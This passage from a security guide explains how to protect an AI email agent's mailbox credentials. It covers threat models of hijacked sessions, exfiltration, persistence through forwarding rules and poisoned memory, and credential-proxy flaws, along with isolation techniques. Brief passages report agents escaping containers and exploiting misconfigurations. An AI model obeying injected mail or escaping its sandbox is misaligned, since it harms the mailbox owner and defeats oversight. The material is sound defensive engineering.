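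The accounts agent has to search old correspondence, read it and reply. It doesn't need to delete mail, change settings or create filters, so its credential shouldn't allow those actions. The Australian Signals Directorate cites an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. Designers often grant such access at the start to avoid trouble, and nobody reduces it later.

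The principle is harder to apply to reading email. A payroll program does the same job every month, but each incoming email can give the agent a different job, so the broker can't know in advance which of the 40,000 messages the agent will need. Fei and colleagues found that if the permissions are fixed at the first request, the agent fails most later tasks.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) offers a way to tie permissions to the request. It describes an incident at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user with no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the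 compiler's permission, which was valid, but could not tell that the compiler was using it on the user's behalf.

An attack through the mailbox doesn't need hidden instructions. A stranger emails the accounts mailbox and asks for copies of recent invoices for another company's account. He has no access to the archive, but the agent does, and the mail service checks only the agent's credential.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one. In the accounts mailbox, the broker could start each session with permission to read only the threads the current sender took part in. The stranger's session would then have no access to any invoices, even though the broker's credential can open all of them.

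This would not help against an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's email account, because the attacker could still reach that supplier's threads. It would also block some legitimate work, such as listing every overdue invoice. The bookkeeper could start a separate session for that, one that can read more of the archive but cannot send mail. That session still needs limits, because archived messages can contain injections too.

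A confused deputy also makes an attack harder to notice. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool that an agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

### What an attacker wants from the accounts mailbox

Ghosh's threat model pairs ten attacker goals with the mechanism that should stop each. For the accounts mailbox, a second control is worth adding to limit the damage if that mechanism fails. The last column of the table below covers the naive build.

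| The attacker's goal | Control that should stop it | Control that limits it if the first fails | What remains in the naive build if the prompt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the credential | The broker keeps it outside the session | The mail service accepts it only briefly and for few operations | Nothing; code in the session can read the token |
| Read the archive | The broker returns only the current sender's threads | Older mail is in an account that this credential can't open | Nothing; the agent can search all 40,000 messages |
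| Send data out | The network blocks unlisted destinations, and the broker holds mail to new recipients | The mail service caps the number and size of outgoing messages | The provider's general sending limits |
| Impersonate the owner | A person approves any message about payment details | Customers confirm new bank details by phone | A customer who becomes suspicious |
| Reset passwords elsewhere | The broker withholds reset links and login codes | The other accounts need a second factor that doesn't arrive by email | Second factors that staff happen to have set up |
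| Persist through forwarding rules | The broker has no operation for filters or settings | The mail administrator blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses | Nothing until someone checks the settings |
| Persist through agent memory | Sessions can't write to memory that later sessions read | Each entry records its source and expires | Nothing, if the agent keeps notes |
| Destroy mail | The broker has no operation for deleting | A backup uses a different credential | The trash folder, unless the session empties it |

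In the naive build, the second column would list only the prompt in all eight rows, so if the prompt failed, no row would have a working control.

The layered design has a smaller version of this problem. The broker enforces many of the controls in the second column, so one bug in it could defeat several at once. The third column therefore relies on the mail service, its administrator, the customers and other systems that keep working if the broker fails. The backup needs its own credential for the same reason. Matsuoka warns that agents able to alter backups can make ordinary recovery fail.

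Attackers can also combine goals. To use a password reset link, for example, an attacker has to get it out of the session or have code in the session open it, so controls on outgoing data can also help protect other accounts. Chu points out that agents can cause harm through a series of permitted actions, none of them harmful alone. He also argues that a control in one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. For example, a forwarding rule runs inside the mail service after the session has ended, so software that watches only sessions won't see the forwarding.

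Memory lets an attacker spread an attack over time. In a scenario Matsuoka constructs, a harmful rule stays in shared memory for months until an ordinary-looking email triggers it. Deleting that email leaves the rule in place. He found no public report, up to early August 2026, of an attack that combined every step, although researchers have demonstrated the steps separately. An accounts agent that doesn't need memory between sessions can avoid this problem by running without it.

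### What official guidance asks designers to assume

Government bodies have begun to publish similar assumptions. CAISI, the AI standards centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for public comment by March 2026 on risks specific to agents. Its notice covered hostile data, models that someone has tampered with, and harmful actions without any attacker.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Some of their other recommendations, such as filters for prompt injection and a second agent that checks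 new tasks against policy, don't count as layers when they depend on a model's judgment.

For threat modelling, the agencies refer designers to lists of known risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, and MITRE, a research organisation. They caution that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's ATLAS focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. Their reading list also includes OWASP's newer list for agentic applications.

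NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the person it works for, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes several controls together. It also concedes that current standards don't fully support all ten principles. The naive build already falls short on identity, because the agent uses the owner's access and the company can't easily tell its actions from the owner's.

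NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published another document on 16 October, about incidents during the training and testing of "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which the agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and it counts an attacker's injection as an instruction. An accounts agent hijacked to delete mail would therefore fall outside the definition, while one that deleted the same mail by mistake might fall within it. The company needs a plan for both, since it would have to recover the mail either way.

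In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises that exclusion. He also objects that the document's list of things to monitor leaves out the access tokens and other credentials that a deployed agent works through. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism fits a mailbox agent well. The session can't rewrite the mail service's own access records, so they can serve as evidence.

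The strictest advice in the joint guidance is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The accounts mailbox doesn't qualify because it contains bank details, disputes and stray payslips. A company that wanted to follow the advice more closely could give the agent a new address for invoice questions, with no old mail in it and no other accounts registered to it. The agent would then have to look up payments in a separate list, and many suppliers would keep writing to the old address.

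## Keeping mailbox credentials out of the session

If the company keeps the accounts agent on the old mailbox, the most urgent repair is to move the token, which the naive build stores where any code in the session can read it. In Salt Labs' test of Manus, the commercial agent ran an emailed script in the same runtime that held the tokens for the owner's connected accounts, so a hostile script could have copied them for use elsewhere. Keeping the agent off the owner's computer protected his files but not those tokens.

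A company can keep the token out of the session in two ways. A credential proxy lets the agent's software make its usual web requests and adds the token to them outside the session. A broker makes the requests itself, and the session can only request named operations from it, such as replying to a thread. A proxy is easier to install because existing software keeps working. It prevents theft of the token fairly well, but the session can still do almost everything the token allows.

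### How a credential proxy works

Tracekit Box, whose virtual machines have no network card, includes a credential proxy, which Ghosh demonstrated with a GitHub token. The steps for a Gmail token for the accounts mailbox would be as follows.

1. The operator gives the token to a program on the host, outside the virtual machine. He binds it to an exact host name (the one that serves Gmail's programming interface) and to one header. Headers are labelled lines at the top of a web request, and tokens usually travel in the one named `Authorization`.
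2. The host program looks for the token in the files, settings and commands meant for the virtual machine. If it finds a copy, it refuses it.
3. Inside the virtual machine, the environment variable holds only a placeholder, which ends in 32 hexadecimal digits. The agent's software puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header as if it were the token.
4. The request goes to the proxy, because there is no other way out. To read the encrypted request, the proxy presents a certificate that the virtual machine trusts for the bound host. It then opens its own encrypted connection to Gmail and checks Gmail's certificate.
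5. If the placeholder is in the right header of a request to the right host, the proxy swaps in the real token and records the secret's name and the host. If the placeholder or the token turns up anywhere else in traffic that the proxy reads, it blocks the request.
6. When the response arrives, the proxy removes any copy of the token before passing it to the session.

An attacker who copies the placeholder has a string that works only through this proxy, and only while the job runs.

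The last step is the least dependable. A service might repeat the request's headers in an error message, so the proxy searches each response for the token as plain text and in four common encodings. Three of the nine flaws that Ghosh found and fixed let some or all of a token through this search. In one, the proxy passed on any response with an unusually low status code without checking it. Docker Sandboxes, a commercial product that also runs agents in virtual machines, masks some secrets in a similar way. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that the masking can't recognise every form, such as a secret split across separate fields. This weakness is tolerable for a mailbox agent because a mail service has little reason to repeat a token in its responses.

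### Proxies that sent secrets to the wrong place

A bigger danger is that the proxy attaches the real token to a request that ends up at the wrong host. Ghosh's most serious finding was an example of this. A web request travels over a connection to one host, but its first line can contain a full address at another. The proxy misread one form of that line as containing no host, so the check passed and the proxy swapped in the real secret. If the server at the host the secret was bound to routed requests by the full address, it could have passed the secret on to another site, and the log would have named only the bound host.

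Docker Sandboxes had a simpler flaw with the same result, listed as CVE-2026-136998. Users can install kits, which are packages that set up an agent and list the services it needs. When a user approves a third-party kit's request for a credential, Docker saves the domains that may receive it. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the proxy later checked only that the user had approved the service, and no longer compared the destination with the saved domains. If an update to the kit listed an attacker's server, the proxy would send the real key there without new approval from the user. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no sign that it had carried a key.

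Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. PCQuest reports that it affected 13 service integrations, from version 0.43.0 until Docker released 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. None of the 13 was a mail integration, but a proxy for mail tokens could fail the same way. The agent didn't have to escape its virtual machine. Docker's repaired version checks the destination against the approved domains, keeps separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens, and treats an approval that lists no domains as if it were missing.

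To fix both flaws, the proxy should compare the actual destination with the approved one every time it releases the token, and the log should record the release as well as the connection.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*, a vulnerability listing, has two more flaws in the same proxy, both dated 8 October 2026. One concerned the OAuth login, during which the provider returns new tokens that the proxy is supposed to mask. The proxy treated capital and small letters in the provider's host name as different, while the network treated them as the same. Code in the sandbox could exploit the mismatch to receive the access and refresh tokens unmasked, if the user completed the login. Docker states that credential values never enter the virtual machine, which is the intended design, but this flaw broke it. A kit's author can also turn the protection off deliberately, with an option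 that passes the real login response through.

The other flaw let hostile code add its own credential to a request, without exposing the owner's. Docker's proxy removed a credential supplied by the session only if the value matched one of the proxy's own placeholders. A different credential in a second header would get through, and some services would then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account. A mailbox agent's session could connect to the approved mail service, log in as the attacker and save the company's archive in the attacker's mailbox. A mail proxy should therefore remove every credential that the session supplies before adding its own.

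### What a session can do with a token it cannot read

An attacker who hijacks the accounts agent can misuse the mailbox even if the proxy has none of these flaws. The session can search Gmail for the word "password", read the results and mail them to a new address. The proxy adds the token every time because each request has the placeholder in the right header and goes to the right host. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the cloud company KloudStax, calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Docker describes a similar limit for SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other machines. The private key stays on the host, but programs in the sandbox can still request signatures made with it.

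The company could add rules about which web addresses the session may request, such as allowing the ones for reading mail and blocking the one for deleting it. This helps, but sending is harder to control. Gmail uses the same web address to send every message, whoever the recipient is, and the recipient is listed inside the encoded message. Mail services also accept batches of requests. Microsoft's interface, for example, lets a program pack up to 20 requests into one, so a rule that checks only the outer web address misses the requests inside. A developer who builds a proxy that can unpack batches, decode messages and compare recipients has written most of a broker.

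### A broker with a few mail operations

*AgentCloak*, by the developer ryanfren, describes a server that acts as a broker between agents and a mailbox. The passwords and tokens stay encrypted in the server's database. The server offers the agent seven tools for searching and reading mail, listing and reading threads, creating and listing drafts, and listing labels. None of them sends or deletes anything. When the agent drafts a reply, the server fills in the recipients from the thread, so the agent doesn't need to handle an address. The agent can't change the server's settings, which the owner manages through a separate web page.

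The accounts agent also has to send. With a broker, its answer to the supplier would go through these steps:

1. The session asks the broker to reply to a particular thread and supplies two sentences of text.
2. The broker checks that this session may use the thread, and takes the recipient from the thread.
3. It applies the company's rules about recipients and payment details.
4. It builds the message, adds the token and calls the mail service.
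5. It tells the session only that the message has gone out or is waiting for approval.

The session never supplies a web address, a header or a finished message, so an attacker can't hide a second recipient in one of them. The attacker can still write a dishonest reply to the supplier, which step 3 has to deal with. The protection would also be lost if a developer added a general-purpose operation that passes any request on to Gmail, because the broker would then be a proxy again.

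The session also has to identify itself to the broker, and whatever it uses for that can become a new mailbox credential. AgentCloak gives the agent an API key, and its setup guide shows owners how to put the key in the agent's configuration file and how to run the server at a public internet address. If an owner does both, anyone who copies the key can use the seven tools from their own computer until the owner revokes it. The accounts broker should accept requests only over a private connection from the machine that runs the session. Each session should have its own key, which expires when the session ends.

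### What each credential opens

The broker will have bugs, so the credential behind it should grant as little access as possible. That credential can allow more than the broker's tools do. AgentCloak's usual connection to Gmail requests two scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. The second also allows sending, although ryanfren describes the two scopes as being for reading mail and creating drafts. AgentCloak's promise that agents can't send therefore depends on its tools, and an attacker who obtained the token could send mail from anywhere.

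The table compares the main choices. IMAP and SMTP are the older standard protocols for reading and sending mail, and Microsoft Graph is the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 mailboxes.

| Credential or permission | What it opens | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| App password, with IMAP and SMTP | Reading, moving, deleting and sending mail | It has no read-only version |
| `gmail.readonly` | Every message and attachment | That includes password reset links and login codes |
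| `gmail.compose` | Drafts and sending | It can send without anyone reviewing the draft |
| `gmail.send` | Sending only | It doesn't restrict the recipient |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, drafting, sending, labelling and moving to trash | It lacks only immediate permanent deletion |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Filters, automatic replies and other settings | A filter keeps working after the token expires |
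| Gmail's full-access scope | Everything in `gmail.modify`, plus permanent deletion | Programs that use IMAP with a Google token need this scope |
| Graph `Mail.Read` | Every message and attachment | In one form it covers every mailbox in the company |
| Graph `Mail.ReadWrite` | Reading, drafting, changing and deleting | It can't send |
| Graph `Mail.Send` | Sending | In one form it can send as any employee |
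| Graph `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | Settings and inbox rules | It can't send directly, but it can create rules that forward mail |
| Service account key with domain-wide delegation | Whatever scopes the administrator lists | It covers every user in the company |

An office may want the agent to write drafts and a person to send them. On Microsoft's service, the company can grant `Mail.ReadWrite` and withhold `Mail.Send`. The mail service will then block the agent from sending, even if the broker fails. The same token can still delete the archive. Gmail has no scope that allows drafts but forbids sending. A company on Gmail can instead keep the drafts in the broker's own storage, connect the agent with only `gmail.readonly`, and have a person send approved replies through a separate program.

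AgentCloak gives the agent the same seven tools however the owner connects the account, but the credentials behind them differ widely in what they allow. Besides OAuth, the owner can use IMAP with an app password, or a script that runs under his own Google account. An app password lets its holder do more than the tools allow, including deleting mail and, on most services, sending it. Ryanfren recommends the script as the fastest way to connect Gmail, but Google's scripting tools for Gmail generally require the full-access scope, so the fastest setup may also allow the most damage if the broker fails.

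Permissions can also reach beyond one mailbox. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which let a program act for a signed-in user, from application permissions, which work without a user. By default, an application permission such as `Mail.Read` covers every mailbox in the organisation. An administrator can restrict it to named mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for companies. However, the restricted grant adds to any organisation-wide grant the program already has, so the restriction has no effect unless the administrator removes the old grant. The administrator can test the restriction by having the program try to open a mailbox that it should not be able to open.

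For an agent that needs only one mailbox, Google's domain-wide delegation is much riskier than an ordinary OAuth approval from that account, although the approval may need renewing from time to time. With delegation, an administrator authorises a service account for a list of scopes, and the account can then act as any user in the company within those scopes. An agent that answers invoice questions would hold a credential that also gives access to the director's mail. That credential is usually a key file that works until someone deletes the key.

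### Where the refresh token lives

A company can move the access token behind a proxy and still leave the refresh token in the session's settings, where the login software put it. The refresh token can be used to obtain new access tokens, and Thakker calls a refresh token in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret by another name".

To renew access, a program sends the refresh token to the provider's token server, usually with a secret that identifies the program. This exchange has to happen outside the session. A simple proxy can't do it by swapping placeholders, because it changes only headers and the refresh token is in the request body. Docker's proxy can instead run a command on the host that prints a current access token, and the refresh token can stay with that command. By default, Docker keeps the result for 55 minutes for built-in services. Docker also warns owners to store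 the command and its files outside any folder that the sandbox can write to, because code in the session could otherwise replace the command and the host would run the replacement.

The broker doesn't need to hold the refresh token either. A small separate service can keep it and give the broker one access token at a time. An intruder who takes over the broker can then use the mailbox while he is there, but once the company shuts him out, any access token he copied expires within about an hour. Thakker recommends combining short-lived tokens with keeping the credential away from the agent, and adds that a token tied to one machine is useless elsewhere. Tying a token this way requires a cryptographic key.

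The company should also use separate credentials for reading and sending. On Gmail, one program could hold a token for `gmail.readonly` and another a token for `gmail.send`. A thief who gets the reading token then can't write to customers as the accounts department, and one who gets the sending token can't search the archive or open password reset links. Registering the two programs as separate applications lets the company cut off sending and leave reading in place, because revoking an application's access to a Google account usually cancels all its permissions for that account at once. The separation also makes the mail service's records easier to interpret. It helps when a token leaks or one of the programs has a bug, but it doesn't restrain a hijacked session that is allowed to request both operations.

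### Whether a broker only moves the risk

A sceptic could object that the token is as powerful as before, and that the company has only moved it to another machine, which is now the obvious target. Thakker largely agrees. He says a proxy doesn't remove an agent's authority but "concentrates it", and warns that putting a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret. Docker concedes a similar problem on Linux machines without a password store, where its software saves secrets in a file that any process with permission to read it can copy.

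A rough calculation shows how far the objection goes. Let s be the expected number of session compromises a year and b the expected number of broker compromises. Let F be the loss when an attacker gets the credential itself, and R the loss when he can only use the broker's operations. If the session holds the credential, the expected loss each year is s × F. With a broker it is

s × R + b × F

which is smaller whenever

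b < s × (1 − R/F)

In the earlier estimate for the accounts mailbox, s was 0.11, or about one compromise every nine years. If the broker's operations limit the loss to a hundredth of F, the broker reduces the expected loss as long as intruders take it over less than about once every nine years. That isn't a demanding standard for a small program that strangers can't reach directly.

Suppose intruders take over the broker once in a hundred years on average. The expected loss falls from 0.11 × F to about 0.011 × F, and the broker accounts for nine-tenths of what is left. So the objection is right that the risk moves to the broker, but wrong about how much remains. After building the broker, the company reduces the risk more by narrowing the credential behind it than by restricting the session further. For example, moving from Gmail's full-access scope to separate reading and sending tokens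 reduces F.

The estimate of b also depends on how the company builds the broker. A mail broker has to handle text from strangers, and code that unpacks HTML and attachments is a common source of security flaws. AgentCloak converts and filters messages in the same server that stores the tokens. A more careful design would do that work in a separate process with no credentials, and the program that holds the token would only fetch and send mail. Each agent should also have its own identity at the broker because, as Thakker notes, agents that share one credential look identical in the logs.

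The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 is the best example in support of the objection. Drift was Salesloft's chat product for sales teams, and customers had connected it to their other systems through OAuth. Attackers stole the tokens Drift held and used them mainly to copy customer records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attack did not require any mistake by those mailbox owners beyond connecting Drift. The tokens worked from the attackers' machines. Google responded by revoking them and disabling the integration.

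A hosted broker has the same weakness as Drift, although Drift wasn't a broker in front of an agent. It stores many customers' tokens in one place, which gives attackers much more reason to break in than the accounts mailbox alone would. Ryanfren runs a hosted version of AgentCloak for people who don't want to set up their own, and any vendor that connects its agent to customers' mailboxes has to store their tokens too. The invented company could run its own broker for its one mailbox, but it would then have to patch and monitor another server, and a neglected server might be easier to break into than a vendor's. A small office that can't do this work may be better off with a vendor's connector and the narrowest scopes available.

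## Isolating the agent's process from the machine

A broker protects the mailbox token only if the session can't break into the broker. If both run on the company's rented server, only the operating system separates them, and a hostile program in the session may get past it. The company can strengthen the separation in several ways. The simplest is a second user account, and the strongest uses processors that protect one virtual machine from everything else on the computer.

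### What the kernel does

A process, a running copy of a program, can calculate and change its own memory on its own. For almost anything else, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks the permissions of the process's user account, then carries out the request or returns an error. It also keeps processes out of each other's memory.

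If the builder of the accounts agent adds a broker but runs it under the same user account as the session, the kernel gives both the same permissions. Code in the session can then read the broker's files, replace its program and, on some systems, attach a debugger and read the token from its memory. A broker inside the agent's own process would be even more exposed, because code can read all the memory of the process it runs in. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, criticise Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for running its policy engine in the same process as the agents. Microsoft doesn't claim kernel-level isolation for the toolkit. It can block a bad tool call from the model, but a hostile program in the same process could tamper with it.

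Separate accounts solve this problem unless the kernel has a flaw. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and every year researchers find flaws in it that let an ordinary process take full control. A process that controls the kernel can read the broker's memory whatever account the broker uses. Abdollahi and colleagues report that AI agents escaped in 2026 from containers and virtual machines meant to confine them.

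A shared machine therefore adds a term to the earlier estimate of the broker's risk. Let s again be the expected number of session compromises a year. Let e be the chance that an attacker who controls a session goes on to take over the broker through the machine they share, and b₀ the expected number of broker compromises a year from other causes. Then

b = b₀ + s × e

With s at 0.11 and b₀ at 0.01, or once in a hundred years, an e of 10% gives b = 0.021, so sharing a machine roughly doubles the risk to the broker. Nobody can measure e well, which is a good reason to put the broker on another machine, where an attacker can target only its few mail operations. The session's machine still needs protection, because other sessions run on it and it enforces some of the rules.

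### User accounts and the OpenSSH precedent

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, had a similar problem in the early 2000s. The part that accepted connections ran with full control of the server, which it needed to use the server's private key and set up each user's login. A bug anywhere in that part could give an attacker control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe how they divided the program into a small monitor that keeps the privileges and an unprivileged child process that handles all the data from the network.

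Until the user has logged in, the child runs under a dedicated user account. The only part of the file system it can access is an empty directory, where it can't create files. To do anything that needs privileges, it sends a request to the monitor over a private connection. For example, the server has to prove its identity by signing some data with its private key. The child can request the signature, but no request returns the key.

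The monitor also tracks the login's progress. At first it accepts only two kinds of request, once each, and others become valid as the login proceeds. It shuts down if it receives an invalid request. The accounts broker could copy this by allowing one reply per session and ending the session at the first request that isn't on its list.

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000, after which two-thirds of the code, counting libraries, ran without privileges. They reviewed known security flaws in OpenSSH, some discovered only after they had built the new version, and concluded that dividing the code this way would have contained them. One flaw was in zlib, a compression library by other programmers, so auditing OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed it. The accounts agent's attachment parser is in a similar position because it is likely to be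 someone else's code processing a stranger's file.

Privilege separation slowed OpenSSH too little to measure reliably. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and an uncompressed 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

Separate accounts still leave both processes on one kernel, and Provos and colleagues assume that the kernel's system calls are secure. The child can also open network connections to other programs on the machine, some of which may trust any local connection. Once a user has logged in, as is the case from the start of a mail session, the child has that user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the child can do whatever the user can.

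### Namespaces

A process running under its own account can usually still see the machine's network and what else is running. Linux namespaces give a group of processes a separate view of both. A container is mostly a set of namespaces with its own files. If the session's container has an empty network namespace, its programs have no connection to other machines. No path inside the container leads to the broker's files.

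All containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel, so, as Ghosh points out, a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. Containers cause little slowdown. When Abdollahi and colleagues put two programs in separate containers, the programs exchanged data at a rate within 13% of what they reached without containers.

In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) runs coding agents in Linux namespaces and gives each a fresh copy of its working files. Copying 1,000 files took 15.6 milliseconds on a file system that lets copies share unchanged data. All 80 attacks Zhao tried succeeded against unprotected agents and failed against protected ones. But the design assumes the kernel is secure, so these tests provide little evidence about an attacker with a kernel exploit. When Zhao switched off any one component, the attacks it guarded against worked again, because the components cover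 different attacks and don't back each other up.

### Filters on system calls and files

Linux has several hundred system calls, and a typical program needs only some of them. Seccomp lets a process install a filter that the kernel applies to each later call. Neither the process nor any program it starts can remove the filter. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, and a custom one can block more. Once the accounts session has started, it mostly reads a few files and exchanges data over connections that are already open. Its filter can therefore block calls that start other programs, attach debuggers or open new network connections.

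Each system call that a seccomp filter blocks puts some kernel code out of the attacker's reach, though permitted calls still go to the shared kernel. The filter can't distinguish one file from another, because it can read only the numbers that the process passes to the kernel, and a file's name is stored elsewhere in memory.

Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files by path, without administrator rights. The process lists the directories it needs, and the kernel then refuses it any other access that the rules cover, even to files its user account could open. The restriction also applies to any program the process starts later. Landlock doesn't restrict programs that were already running, and it can't protect against an attacker who takes over the kernel.

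OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, uses both Landlock and seccomp. A small process starts the agent with a Landlock list, uses seccomp to intercept each attempt to open a network connection, and passes the attempt to a supervisor, which decides whether to allow it. Both mechanisms add a kernel check to the calls they cover, which should barely slow an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

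### gVisor and Firecracker

gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the real one. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. An attacker who wants to exploit the real kernel first has to take over gVisor, and even then can make only a limited set of calls. The real kernel remains shared, and gVisor has flaws of its own. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that found some in its network code.

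How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. Anthropic reports that pure calculation runs at about normal speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files take 10 to 200 times as long. The accounts session opens most of its files when it starts, so any delay would come mainly then.

Firecracker runs a micro-VM, a virtual machine with only the few simulated devices that a small job needs. Programs inside it use the virtual machine's own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still escape the virtual machine. That requires a flaw in Firecracker, in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, or in the processor, all of which the micro-VM shares with the host. According to Anthropic, a micro-VM starts in under 125 milliseconds and uses under 5 MiB of extra memory.

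Anthropic notes that a virtual machine isn't necessarily safer than gVisor, because its security depends heavily on the code that simulates its devices. Firecracker comes with a tool called the jailer, which restricts the Firecracker process in case an attacker breaks out of the virtual machine into it. The version of Tracekit Box that Ghosh describes doesn't use the jailer, though it keeps Firecracker's own seccomp filter. An owner who installs a sandbox because it uses Firecracker should check whether it also runs the jailer.

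### Airlock's two virtual machines

In all of these designs, an attacker who takes over the host can read the memory of everything on it. In a confidential virtual machine (VM), the processor and its firmware protect the VM's memory even from the host. Intel and AMD processors support confidential VMs, as does a newer Arm design, which Abdollahi and colleagues chose for Airlock.

Airlock uses two virtual machines (VMs). The first runs the agent, its tools and any agents it starts. The second contains the supervisor, the user's policies, the credentials and the logging program. The agent's VM has no network card or disk of its own. Its files and network connections all go through two simulated devices, which the second VM operates using a block of memory that only the two VMs can access. The firmware stops the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host, and neither the agent's kernel nor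 the host can change that rule while the VM is running.

A connection to a website over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, goes through these steps:

1. A small process in the agent's VM intercepts the attempt and forwards it to the supervisor in the second VM.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. The second VM records the connection in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, and waits for confirmation.
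4. It opens the connection through its own network card. If the request needs a credential, the supervisor adds it as a credential proxy would.

Requests for files go to a monitor in the second VM. OpenShell also restricts the agent with Landlock inside the first VM, but the monitor covers every process there, including the one that applies the Landlock rules.

An attacker who takes over the first VM, including its kernel, can forge requests from any process in it. But the supervisor already treats all requests from that VM as untrusted, and the attacker still can't change the policy, read the credentials or alter the log. If he then takes over the second VM, he gets the credentials and can ignore the policy. The entries in the outside ledger survive, except that he may be able to suppress entries for the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups, because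 those don't wait for confirmation.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the overhead on their development board, which imitates the Arm features in software, so the figures for real hardware will differ. They gave OpenClaw 12 tasks and ran each six times. The baseline was OpenShell in a single confidential VM.

| Measurement | Baseline | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Message of 64 bytes, there and back | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
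| Message of 256 KB, there and back | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Local processing per task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Whole task, without the outside ledger | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Whole task, with the outside ledger | No ledger | 95.0 seconds |

Large transfers slowed the most, with throughput 51% to 70% lower. Most file operations lost no more than 14%, though writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long. The user would notice little of this, because calls to the model took up more than 70% of each task. The ledger added about a quarter of a second to each new HTTPS connection. The researchers measured only speed and didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

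Airlock has limits beyond the exclusions in its threat model. It doesn't close every hidden channel, so an agent working with a hostile host could still signal to the host, for example through the timing of the agent's operations. Airlock also doesn't by itself stop someone from replacing the stored files with an older copy.

The company can't buy Airlock, but it could run the broker in a rented confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. This would make it harder for the hosting company, or an intruder there, to read the mailbox token from memory. For a small office, though, a hijacked session is much more likely than a hostile hosting company, and running the broker on an ordinary second machine already addresses most of the risk from a hijacked session.

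### IronCurtain

Provos has since applied the OpenSSH idea to agents. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) introduced his open-source system in February. The system has two kinds of sandbox, which Provos calls Code Mode and Docker Mode in *IronCurtain*.

In Code Mode, the model writes short TypeScript programs, which run in an isolated part of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The programs have no access to files, the network or environment variables, and can call only a fixed set of functions. Docker Mode is for agents such as Claude Code that need to run commands. The agent runs in a container that has no network but is connected to proxies on the host, which handle the agent's tool calls and its requests to the model.

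In both modes, each tool call goes to a trusted process that allows it, refuses it or asks the owner. This process has the same role as OpenSSH's monitor. IronCurtain's website gives the example of `gmail.sendEmail`, which takes the recipient as a separate value, so a rule can check whether that person is in the owner's contacts. This check would be much harder with an encoded web request. The mail credential stays with the trusted process and the tool servers, the programs that carry out approved calls. Each tool server has its own sandbox, so a bug in the one that fetches web pages shouldn't expose the mailbox.

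The owner writes the policy in plain English, and IronCurtain turns it into fixed rules, so no model has to enforce it. The owner should still read the finished rules, since any mistake in the translation would be enforced too. An optional feature puts a small model in the approval path, where it decides whether the owner has already asked for an action. The model receives only the owner's words and cleaned-up details of the request, so an attacker has little opportunity to influence it. But the feature still relies on a model's judgment, so the owner should leave it off for the accounts mailbox.

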